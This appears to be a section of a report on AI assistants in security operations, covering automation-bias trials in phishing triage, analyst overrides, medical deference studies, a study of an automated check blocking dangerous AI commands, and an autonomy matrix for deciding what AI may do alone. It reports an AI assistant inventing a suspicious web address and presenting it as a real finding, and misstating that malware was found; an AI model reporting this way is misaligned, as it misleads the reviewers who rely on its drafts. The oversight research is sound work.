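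Two of the first four configurations found about as many flaws with false assurances as with true notes, but both tended to call most functions vulnerable, which left less room for reassurance to change their answers. Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, so their results show what a false assurance does once it reaches the model. The harm in practice also depends on how often real tools produce false assurances. A full set of true notes improved accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance.

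Liu and Gao told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify. This worked at first but failed when they repeated the test on new data. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes had failed recovered 12 points for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. This fits what Tsegai and colleagues found in alert triage, where a review that shared the original reasoning did more harm than good.

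Suppose a scanner wrongly reports that an update fixed a flaw, and an AI reads that report and agrees. The risk manager takes the AI's agreement as confirmation from a second source and accepts the remaining risk with some confidence. But the AI only repeated the scanner's error, and its summary may not show that it relied on the scanner alone.

Liu and Gao tested whether models can find flaws, so their results don't give an error rate for ranking known flaws or scoring suppliers. But the kind of assurance that misled the models also appears in supplier reviews, since a supplier's questionnaire consists largely of claims about its own security. The AI may also be less able to check those claims than the models in this experiment, which had the code.

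### Causes common to all three

Some errors happen because the AI's data lacks the facts it needs. Tsegai and colleagues note that many alerts correctly match a suspicious pattern even though the activity is legitimate in that organization. To recognize this, the AI would need to know what an account is for, or whether someone had approved maintenance that night. AIDA had no access to such information, and the AI assistant in the university SOC had the same problem with the students' network tunnels.

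The same gap affects access reviews. An employee who moved from payroll to marketing but still opens the payroll system now and then will pass Microsoft's 30-day sign-in rule, because the rule checks whether people use their access, not whether they need it. An emergency account that an engineer uses once a year fails the same rule and is recommended for removal. The engineer will probably complain, but the former payroll employee has no reason to mention that they still have access.

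The example also shows that a system can treat missing data as a reason for caution. Microsoft's rule recommends denial when there is no recent sign-in. In triage, the AI tended to treat an empty search as grounds for dismissal, until Tsegai and colleagues built a system that treated it as an unanswered question. An organization can therefore choose how its product handles missing data. It needs to know what the product does by default, as well as how the AI reports the gap to a reviewer.

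An AI also tends to repeat errors like these, because the same model with the same instructions and data will often treat similar cases the same way. Gemma's 100 identical "benign" verdicts are an extreme example. Members of a team tend to make different mistakes, so if one analyst misjudges an alert, another may judge the next one correctly.

When one attack sets off several alerts, the chance that the AI misses all of them depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose there are five alerts and the AI has a 40% chance of missing each. The chance of missing all five is about 1% (0.4⁵) if the errors are independent, but 40% if the AI makes the same error every time. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and the miss rate per alert doesn't show where.

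Some variety is possible even with a single model. In the 1,247-alert test, the five ordinary approaches used the same model and records and differed only in how they investigated. The best of them caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, but 199 were caught by at least one of the five. All five missed the other 26, and 20 of those came from one scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress.

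An average error rate can hide such a blind spot. If the AI catches every attack alert except those of one type, which make up 3% of the total, its miss rate is 3%, which sounds safe. But an attacker who discovers that type can use it repeatedly. Attackers may also try to influence what the AI reads so that it makes the error they need.

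## How often staff follow wrong advice

An AI's wrong verdict does damage only if the reviewer accepts it. Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its phishing triage agent to measure how often security analysts accept wrong verdicts. The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious and labels each one malicious or benign. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that analysts who saw a wrong "benign" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while analysts working without the AI missed 17%.

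### The phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each of them to classify 25 emails. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which were malicious according to expert graders. Analysts could open a folder for each email with screenshots, a list of links and the attachments. Bono divided them at random into three groups:

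- 52 analysts got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations. The emails it called malicious came first.
- 59 analysts got the emails in the same order as the second group but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono added errors to study. To create a false "benign" verdict, he reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation that suited a harmless one. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a real one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one false "benign" verdict and one false "malicious" verdict. The other 23 verdicts, on four attacks and 19 harmless emails, were correct.

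Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "benign" verdicts were right, and these rates were accurate for the emails they received. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one.

| Email | AI's verdict | Agreed after seeing the verdict | Gave the same answer without AI |
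|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Benign | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

The last row means the catch rate fell from 83% to 54%. When the AI called the email benign, analysts missed about a third of the attacks they would have caught on their own (29 ÷ 83 = 35%). More than half of the analysts still rejected the false verdict, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw.

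Their deference also reduced false alarms. Each analyst in this group saw 20 "benign" verdicts, of which 19 were right. On the same 20 emails, an analyst without the AI would on average have raised 6.7 false alarms and missed 0.17 attacks. With the AI, the averages were 2.7 false alarms and 0.46 missed attacks, so analysts avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack they missed. This is a net gain under the trial's scoring, which gives an attack four times the weight of a harmless email, but a net loss for a SOC where a missed phishing email costs more than handling 14 false alarms.

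### Why analysts question "malicious" more than "benign"

False "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference to how often analysts wrongly flagged emails. Analysts agreed with 54% of these verdicts, while analysts without the AI wrongly flagged 48% of the same kind of email.

This is partly because analysts were already inclined to be suspicious. Without the AI, they flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails. The scoring encouraged this, because an analyst could earn the most points by answering "malicious" whenever the chance of an attack was above one in five. A "malicious" verdict from the AI changed few answers because it matched the analysts' existing leaning, whereas a "benign" verdict went against it.

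The accuracy figures that Bono gave the analysts probably added to this. An analyst who believes that "benign" verdicts are right 95% of the time starts with a 5% chance of an attack and needs fairly strong evidence from the email to raise it above 20%. Some of the deference was therefore reasonable given what the analysts knew.

Malicious and benign verdicts also require different kinds of checking. In one of Bono's examples, the agent called an email malicious because it was a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain. An analyst can check that explanation by looking at the link. In another, the agent called a newsletter benign because it had found no evidence of phishing. To refute that explanation, an analyst has to find something the agent didn't mention.

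Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 minutes for those without the AI. They spent 1.8 minutes on each harmless email, compared with 2.4, though this difference could be due to chance. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they match the reported total only as minutes.) The AI appears to have drawn attention toward the emails it flagged. This helps analysts catch false alarms but not attacks that the AI labeled benign.

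### How reliable the 46% figure is

Each analyst saw only one false "benign" verdict, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts with the AI and 9 of 52 without it. With so few cases, the true increase in missed attacks could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points. Bono also made all the false "benign" verdicts from ten emails, so the result partly depends on how convincing those ten were. The trial is good evidence that such verdicts cause analysts to miss attacks, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many.

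The trial also doesn't establish that analysts resist the false "malicious" verdicts, because its results are compatible with an effect of up to about 24 points.

The order of the emails may account for some of the gap. Analysts with the AI always saw the false "benign" verdict after the five emails labeled malicious, while analysts without it could see the same attack at any point. Data from the group that had the AI's order without its verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but Bono's table of agreement rates omits that group.

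The rate at work could be higher or lower than in the trial. The analysts in the trial were using the agent for the first time and knew that about one "benign" verdict in 20 was wrong. Analysts who have seen months of correct verdicts may be less careful. On the other hand, a missed attack in the trial would have harmed nobody, and the pay scheme rewarded speed.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. He reports in his abstract that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but he doesn't mention there what they did with "benign" ones. Microsoft has a reason to exaggerate the 46%, because Bono uses it to defend the product's practice of closing "benign" cases without an analyst seeing them. He argues that analysts would mostly agree with the AI anyway.

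Bono's conclusion that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs" is weaker than his result on false "benign" verdicts. It concerns recall, the share of all attacks caught, and assumes that analysts review only the emails the agent calls malicious. If the agent catches 80% of attacks, recall is then 70%, compared with 79% for analysts without the AI. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the estimated drop was 4 points, with a p-value of 0.497.

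With a p-value that high, chance could easily produce a drop of this size, though the drop may still be real. Judging by the p-value and the estimate, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. The trial was therefore too small to answer one of Bono's research questions, which was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either side of manual work.

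In the trial itself, analysts reviewed every email. The table implies that those with the AI caught about 81% of all attacks. They caught the four attacks that the AI flagged 88% of the time and the one it missed 54% of the time. Analysts without the AI caught 79% or 82%, depending on which of Bono's tables is used, and relying on the AI's verdicts alone would have caught 80%. The AI therefore hardly changed how many attacks these analysts caught, and mainly reduced their false alarms.

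### Analysts who overrule the AI

Analysts in a working SOC can seem much less deferential. The university analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues changed a third of the AI assistant's verdicts, but they disagreed with it outright on seven of the 108 tickets. In all seven, the AI had labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign.

The AI was clearly wrong in one of the seven cases. A computer had contacted a public service that tells visitors their internet address. Some data-stealing malware also contacts such services, and the alert linked to a sample of that malware as background. The AI wrote as though the sample had been found on the computer.

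Banstola and colleagues describe the other six as judgment calls. In four of them, a firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The AI called the traffic malicious, while the analysts called it benign because it had not got through. Both labels are defensible, since the AI's describes the kind of traffic and the analysts' describes whether it did harm.

The analysts reused most of what the AI wrote. Banstola and colleagues scored how closely the wording of each filed report matched the AI's draft. The median was 96.7%, on a scale where even a report written from scratch would score about 50%. Analysts filed 35 drafts word for word and discarded the text of ten. When the analyst's verdict directly contradicted the AI's, the median fell to 67.9%.

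But analysts sometimes reused the AI's text without accepting its advice. On 34 tickets, they deleted the action the AI had recommended, usually keeping nearly everything else. They also removed the AI's statements of uncertainty from 26 tickets, so later readers would not know the AI had been unsure.

Few analysts questioned the AI during an investigation. Analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the AI had invented it, though the draft had presented it just like a real finding.

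Banstola and colleagues write that their observations seem to ease the concern about overtrust. This is persuasive for alarms that the AI raises, and it fits the trial, where analysts rejected 46% of the false "malicious" verdicts. The observations provide little evidence about attacks that the AI calls benign. Analysts in the trial rejected 14% of correct "benign" verdicts. At that rate, the university analysts would have overridden about five of the 38 "benign" verdicts they received, but they apparently overrode none. The comparison is rough because the trial's scoring encouraged suspicion and the university analysts chose their own tickets, but it gives no sign that the university analysts questioned "benign" verdicts more than the trial analysts did.

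The setting also encouraged caution. Managers offered the assistant only to experienced analysts, and it had no official status, so analysts used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if a SOC formally adopted such a system. In the last two weeks of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### From cockpits to clinics

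Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published a study of professional pilots in 1998. The following year, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a highly reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments. People with the computer missed events that it failed to flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. Some also followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them.

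In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias as problems in how people divide their attention. Bono's timing results are consistent with this explanation, since analysts with the AI spent more of their time on malicious emails.

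Much of the experimental evidence now comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

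In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases, or 35%. The rate depended heavily on how they judged the sources:

- When at least one source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, they switched in 15 of 23 cases.
- When none did, they switched in two of 25.

Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in a source, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can be more likely to accept a wrong verdict when it comes with evidence that only appears to support it. The false "benign" verdicts in Bono's trial came with explanations of this kind.

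Some other medical results can't be compared with the 46% because they count all cases, including those in which the AI was right. They therefore depend on how often the AI errs as well as on how often people follow its errors. In a trial of AI assistance for lung pathology, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in only 0.2% of observations. Bono's result also looks small when calculated this way, at about 1.2% of all decisions (one false "benign" verdict in 25 emails, multiplied by a 29-point increase in misses).

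Research on security operations centers (SOCs) rarely measures how often analysts follow wrong advice. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles and reviewed 48. They found automation throughout incident response, mostly in detecting attacks and responding to them, and clear support for keeping people involved. The review sets out design requirements for SOC tools but does not estimate how often analysts accept wrong verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) still reports few studies of how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions.

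One of Tilbury and Flowerday's requirements is that a tool disclose how accurate it has been. The analysts in Bono's trial had this information, and nearly half of them accepted the false "benign" verdict anyway. More might have accepted it without the accuracy figures, but the trial had no comparison group that lacked them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of tasks, including medical diagnosis, writing and data labeling. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size and duration appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An organization therefore can't assume that the rate in phishing triage applies to its access reviews or risk decisions, which none of these experiments tested.

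### Who defers more

Experience seems to protect people only partly from following wrong advice. In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops overstate the harm relative to having no AI, because the correct suggestions also helped the radiologists. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set, a high error rate for a medical product.

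Other medical studies also find that junior staff and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Evidence from security is less clear. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than others in Bono's trial, perhaps because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. Familiarity with the task may therefore matter more than years in the job. But Bono didn't publish separate figures on how often junior and senior analysts accepted false verdicts.

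General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Half received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations without those errors and averaged 84.9%. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger than the difference in averages. More specific help may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warnings about individual cases, together with the AI's benchmark accuracy, raised scores by 7.6 points.

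People also defer more when disagreeing takes effort. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so required extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where people rely more on an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

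In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that people relied more on an AI when detecting network intrusions, a complex task, than when spotting phishing emails. But the two tasks used different AI models and mostly different people, so complexity may not explain the difference. None of the 58 participants was a professional security analyst, and each judged only two or three cases with the AI. The study also found that participants accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not the answers were correct.

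The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* appeared to move further toward the AI's estimate when they had less time. But *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology study of a related effect, in which people become surer of their own mistake when the AI makes it too. Time pressure weakened that effect. Both results could be true, because rushed people may rely more on advice that differs from their view and take less notice of advice that confirms it. Neither study involved security alerts, and Bono paid analysts for speed but did not compare different levels of time pressure.

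An AI's track record probably also affects how often staff follow its wrong advice, although the experiments described here don't isolate that effect. Dratsch and colleagues first showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions to make the supposed AI credible, and the radiologists then followed many of the wrong ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, people's early experience with a system strongly affects how they use it later, and people with a more favorable attitude toward AI correct fewer of its errors. A SOC that first uses an AI on easy alerts may therefore lead its analysts to trust it before they have seen it fail.

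Some of this deference would also occur with a human adviser. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. A wrong note from a colleague might therefore mislead an analyst too, although one colleague rarely advises on every alert in the queue.

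Relying on an AI for months may also make people worse at catching its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI three months after AI support began. If the same happens in a SOC, a test of newly trained analysts will overstate how many of the AI's wrong verdicts they would catch later.

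## Choosing which decisions the AI may make

Reviewers catch only some of an AI's errors, so an organization has to choose which decisions justify the time a person's approval takes. It can let the AI make the other decisions alone or leave them entirely to people. Practitioners disagree about which decisions belong in each group, partly because they are thinking of different actions.

### The dispute over human approval

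Aadithya Francis, who has worked on access systems for 20 years, argues in an article for ISC2, an association of security professionals, that humans should control access decisions. Auditors and regulators expect a reason for each decision, and according to Francis most AI systems can't give one that a person could defend. The organization also stays accountable for access that an AI wrongly grants, and the industry has no established standard for certifying such systems.

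Another argument is that an AI lacks business context. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The manager also feared that the AI could act on a wrong verdict and block a business partner or isolate a critical server.

The need for explanations sometimes favors software over people. Microsoft's 30-day sign-in rule is easy to explain, but a reviewer who approved 200 names in ten minutes may be unable to explain any of those approvals. Francis concedes that overloaded reviewers rubber-stamp.

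Critics of human approval say that it is too slow. According to an article from AFCEA, a military communications association, approval to isolate a compromised server often takes about 20 minutes. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, wants AI to remove threats "without waiting for human approval at every step". Other critics say that approval is often a formality. An article from ASIS International, an association for security managers, argues that automation bias cancels out the intended oversight, so people should audit the rules an AI follows rather than its individual actions.

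Even Aubley, whose company sells autonomous defense software, would have staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems. Francis does accept AI decisions in narrow, low-risk areas. A column in SecurityWeek makes human approval the default but allows automated containment in the first seconds of an attack. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) also asked for human oversight of high-risk actions. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about routine cases and about which actions count as high-risk.

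Two analysts interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about whether to automate responses. One considered it too risky, while the other thought delay was more dangerous and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Security chiefs in the study called automation essential because of the number of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model for part of incident response, where it handled alerts such as an account signing in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. For triage, however, a majority of the 25 practitioners preferred assistance to automation.

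Both analysts could be right about different accounts. Let q be the probability that an alert is a real attack, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and D the extra damage a real attack does while everyone waits for approval. Acting at once is cheaper on average when qD is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (F + D).

Suppose locking out an office worker by mistake costs $200 and waiting during a real attack costs $20,000. Immediate lockout costs less on average if more than about 1% of such alerts are real. If the account runs a payment system and a mistaken lockout costs $50,000, the threshold rises to about 71%. These thresholds assume that the person who approves the lockout would decide correctly. If that person often errs too, there is less reason to wait for approval.

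In the large environment cited by Ndichu and colleagues, about one in 10,000 alerts was linked to an attack, so the average alert falls below even the 1% threshold. An organization that wants automatic lockouts therefore needs alerts that rarely fire by mistake.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a blog post by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, recommends, for example, immediately cutting off a machine and locking the stolen accounts when an alert reports a program copying stored passwords from the machine's memory. Such alerts seldom have an innocent cause, and ordinary security software can respond this way without generative AI.

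MalwareTech also cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike to show how little time defenders have. In 2025, attackers took an average of 29 minutes after first gaining access to reach another machine or obtain higher privileges, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A 20-minute approval is quick enough for the average attack but not for the fastest. Many organizations lose more time after triage, while other departments discuss the response. If the discussion takes 30 minutes, an AI that triages instantly still doesn't help stop the average attacker in time. Speed is therefore a better argument for automating a few containment steps than for letting an AI make every decision.

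Analysts may not want to share decisions with software. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred that either people or automation handle a task entirely, and showed little desire for a mix of the two. An AI that recommends actions for a person to approve is one such mix. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show that shared work produces worse decisions, but analysts who dislike the arrangement may put little effort into it. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually.

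### How much approval catches

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the largest test of whether people stop dangerous actions by an AI. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, ran the test with Claude Code, a tool in which an AI writes software and runs commands on a computer. The tool can ask the user to approve each command. In "auto mode", a separate automated check reviews the commands instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

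Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check on the same commands. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

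| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers were a poor backup for the check because they caught only 5% of the commands it missed.

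The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. A manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expected the same in SOCs, where people would skip one review because the AI had been working well, then skip more, until the AI made most decisions "and we are not even noticing it".

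In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command or take a similar step, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so not every rejection is a caught error. Still, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. A SOC could therefore ask an analyst to approve a plan for containing an intrusion and let the AI carry out the routine steps.

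The 13.6% may not apply directly to security staff, for several reasons. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a mistake couldn't damage their own systems. They were coding when the requests interrupted them, whereas the analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial had only to judge emails, and they caught 54% of the attacks that the AI wrongly labeled benign. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the results of a busy manager confirming access requests between other tasks.

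The 89% also has limits, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and of the general kind that the check is meant to stop. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Deliberate attacks can also be harder to catch than accidental errors. In a separate test, the check missed 12% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward.

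Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the sessions, so other differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

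### Decisions that people make badly without help

Leaving a decision to people makes sense only if they can make it reasonably well. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) tested this for conditional access policies in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*. These policies set when and how people may sign in, for example by requiring a second proof of identity or blocking an outdated sign-in method.

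The Microsoft team recruited 162 identity administrators from a freelance marketplace and gave them four tasks in a simulated small organization. It randomly assigned 79 of them to receive suggestions from Microsoft's AI agent. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools. The maximum score on each task was 1.

| Task | Average score without the agent | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
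| Find which recommended policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Plan the gradual introduction of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right policy | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Administrators with the agent scored 48% higher overall and took 43% less time, after the team adjusted for differences in accuracy. The largest gain was in finding missing policies. That task used an F1 score, which combines the share of missing policies an administrator found with the share of their answers that were correct. For example, an administrator who found 46% of the missing policies, with 46% of their answers correct, would score 0.46.

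These results support giving administrators the agent's suggestions, since people without the agent did very badly at finding gaps. But an organization that approved the assisted group's answers would still have left many gaps open. Bono and colleagues don't report the agent's own score, so the trial can't show whether the administrators corrected its mistakes or introduced new ones. They also acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance.

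The trial therefore provides no evidence for letting the agent change policies on its own. The product has an intermediate setting in which the agent creates a policy in "report-only" mode, so the organization can see whom the policy would affect before an administrator decides whether to enforce it.

### Closing "benign" emails unseen

Microsoft's phishing agent already closes emails it classifies as benign without an analyst seeing them. An organization can use Bono's figures to estimate what it gives up by allowing this.

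Suppose employees report 1,000 emails and 120 (12%) are malicious, close to the 11.88% in Bono's sample of real reports. Suppose also that the agent catches 80% of the malicious emails (recall) and that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right (precision). According to Bono, these rates are close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

| | Malicious emails | Harmless emails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
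| Agent's verdict is "malicious" | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Agent's verdict is "benign" | 24 | 856 | 880 |

If analysts reviewed all 880 "benign" verdicts and caught 54% of the attacks among them, the same share as in the trial, they would find 13 attacks. At 1.8 minutes per email (the trial's table says seconds, but its totals are consistent only with minutes), this would take about 26 hours, or two hours per attack found.

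The review would also produce false alarms. Analysts in the trial rejected 14% of correct "benign" verdicts. At that rate, they would flag about 120 harmless emails here, or nine for each attack found. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, the analyst time rises to about three and a half hours per attack found.

The review is worth its cost if the average damage from a missed attack exceeds the cost of finding one, which is about $265 if an analyst's time costs $75 an hour. If one missed phishing email in 1,000 leads to a $1 million breach, the average damage is $1,000 and the review pays for itself. If only one in 10,000 does, the average is $100 and the review costs more than it saves. These amounts are illustrative, and an organization should use its own incident costs.

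The damage also depends on who received the email. A successful attack on someone who can approve payments or administer accounts usually does more damage than one on an employee with little access. If such people receive 10% of the reported emails, reviewing the AI's "benign" verdicts on those emails takes under three hours per 1,000 reports. The organization could close the rest without human review, except those the AI refers to a person without giving a verdict.

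Having a second analyst recheck the "malicious" verdicts that the first rejected looks like an even better use of time. In the trial, analysts rejected 12% of correct "malicious" verdicts and 46% of false ones. At those rates, they would dismiss about 12 real attacks and 11 harmless emails from the 120 flagged in the example. A second analyst could recheck those 23 emails in little more than an hour. This could recover up to 12 attacks, almost as many as from 26 hours spent on the "benign" pile, though the second analyst would probably miss some too.

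Analysts agreed with the AI's false "benign" verdicts partly because they had seen those verdicts, which weakens Bono's argument that these emails can be closed because analysts mostly agree with the AI anyway. Analysts working without the AI caught 83% of the same attacks, which would mean 20 of the 24 in this example. Review without the verdict would therefore find more attacks, but it would take about 1.8 hours per attack found, because these analysts spent about 2.4 minutes on each harmless email. They would also flag about 300 harmless emails.

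The review time per attack found depends heavily on the agent's recall. If precision stayed the same, it would be about one hour at 60% recall and about eight hours at 95%, before counting false alarms. An organization that doesn't know its agent's recall therefore can't tell whether closing emails unseen is sensible.

### Sorting decisions and recording them

For each action, the organization can start by asking how much damage a mistake could do, whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads, and how much time there is to decide. The last column below gives reasonable starting points, not results from a trial.

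| Decision | Damage if it is wrong | Can someone undo it in time? | Time available | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation after a highly reliable alert | One person can't work | Yes, within minutes | Seconds or minutes | AI, up to a set number of machines |
| Isolate a live server | A service stops | Often not before customers notice | Minutes | On-call staff |
| Close a reported email as benign | An attack continues | Only if somebody notices it | Hours | AI, except for high-risk recipients |
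| Remove unused access | Someone loses access they need | Usually, after they complain | Days or weeks | AI, except for emergency accounts |
| Grant administrator rights | Someone can misuse sensitive systems | Removing the rights doesn't undo misuse | Hours or days | A person |
| Leave a known flaw unrepaired | An attacker can exploit it | Not after a break-in | Days | A person, with an expiry date |

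The time column shows which decisions are urgent. An attacker may need only minutes to reach another machine, but an access review can last weeks. Slow approval is therefore a reason to automate some containment, but not to let an AI grant administrator rights.

A live server is a difficult case because a mistake is harmful and time is short. The organization can sometimes choose an action that is easier to undo, such as blocking the server's outgoing traffic while the service keeps running. Zeltser gives a similar example for phishing. If an AI quarantines suspicious emails instead of deleting them permanently, an administrator can restore any it removed by mistake, so the AI can safely have more freedom.

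Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix is a table for recording these choices, with one row for each workflow. It divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, because an AI that may safely read mailboxes shouldn't necessarily delete anything from them. Each type of action gets one of five levels:

- **L0, Manual:** people do the work without AI.
- **L1, Advisory:** the AI recommends and a person acts.
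- **L2, Supervised:** the AI acts after a person approves.
- **L3, Conditional:** the AI acts alone within recorded limits, and people handle the exceptions.
- **L4, Independent:** the AI acts alone, and people review its actions afterward.

An action counts as a deletion if the AI can't reverse all its effects in the same system without a saved copy. Isolating a machine is a write because the AI can reconnect it. Stopping a program is a deletion because it erases the contents of the program's memory, which may include evidence of an attack.

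Zeltser fills in this row for isolating endpoints, meaning workstations and servers. The values are invented examples.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Endpoint isolation, starting with a detection |
| Autonomy | Read: L4. Write (isolate machines): L2 |
| Accountable person | SOC manager, or the on-call incident response lead after hours |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation. The response lead approves any server or more than five workstations |
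| Remaining risk and safeguard | The AI could isolate a machine the business needs. Each isolation alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a machine in minutes |
| Reevaluation and expiry | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the AI at L2 or return it there. An accurate quarter can justify L3, for high-confidence detections and up to five workstations per incident. The row expires on the organization's default date |

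The promotion rule needs a minimum number of cases. If the AI isolated 20 machines in a quarter without a mistake, its true rate of false isolations could still plausibly be as high as 14%. The rule also counts only machines the AI shouldn't have isolated, not attacks it should have acted on, so an AI could meet it by doing very little. In a similar example from a shorter version of the matrix published by the SANS Institute, the AI loses autonomy after removing two legitimate emails in a quarter, which it could also avoid by doing very little.

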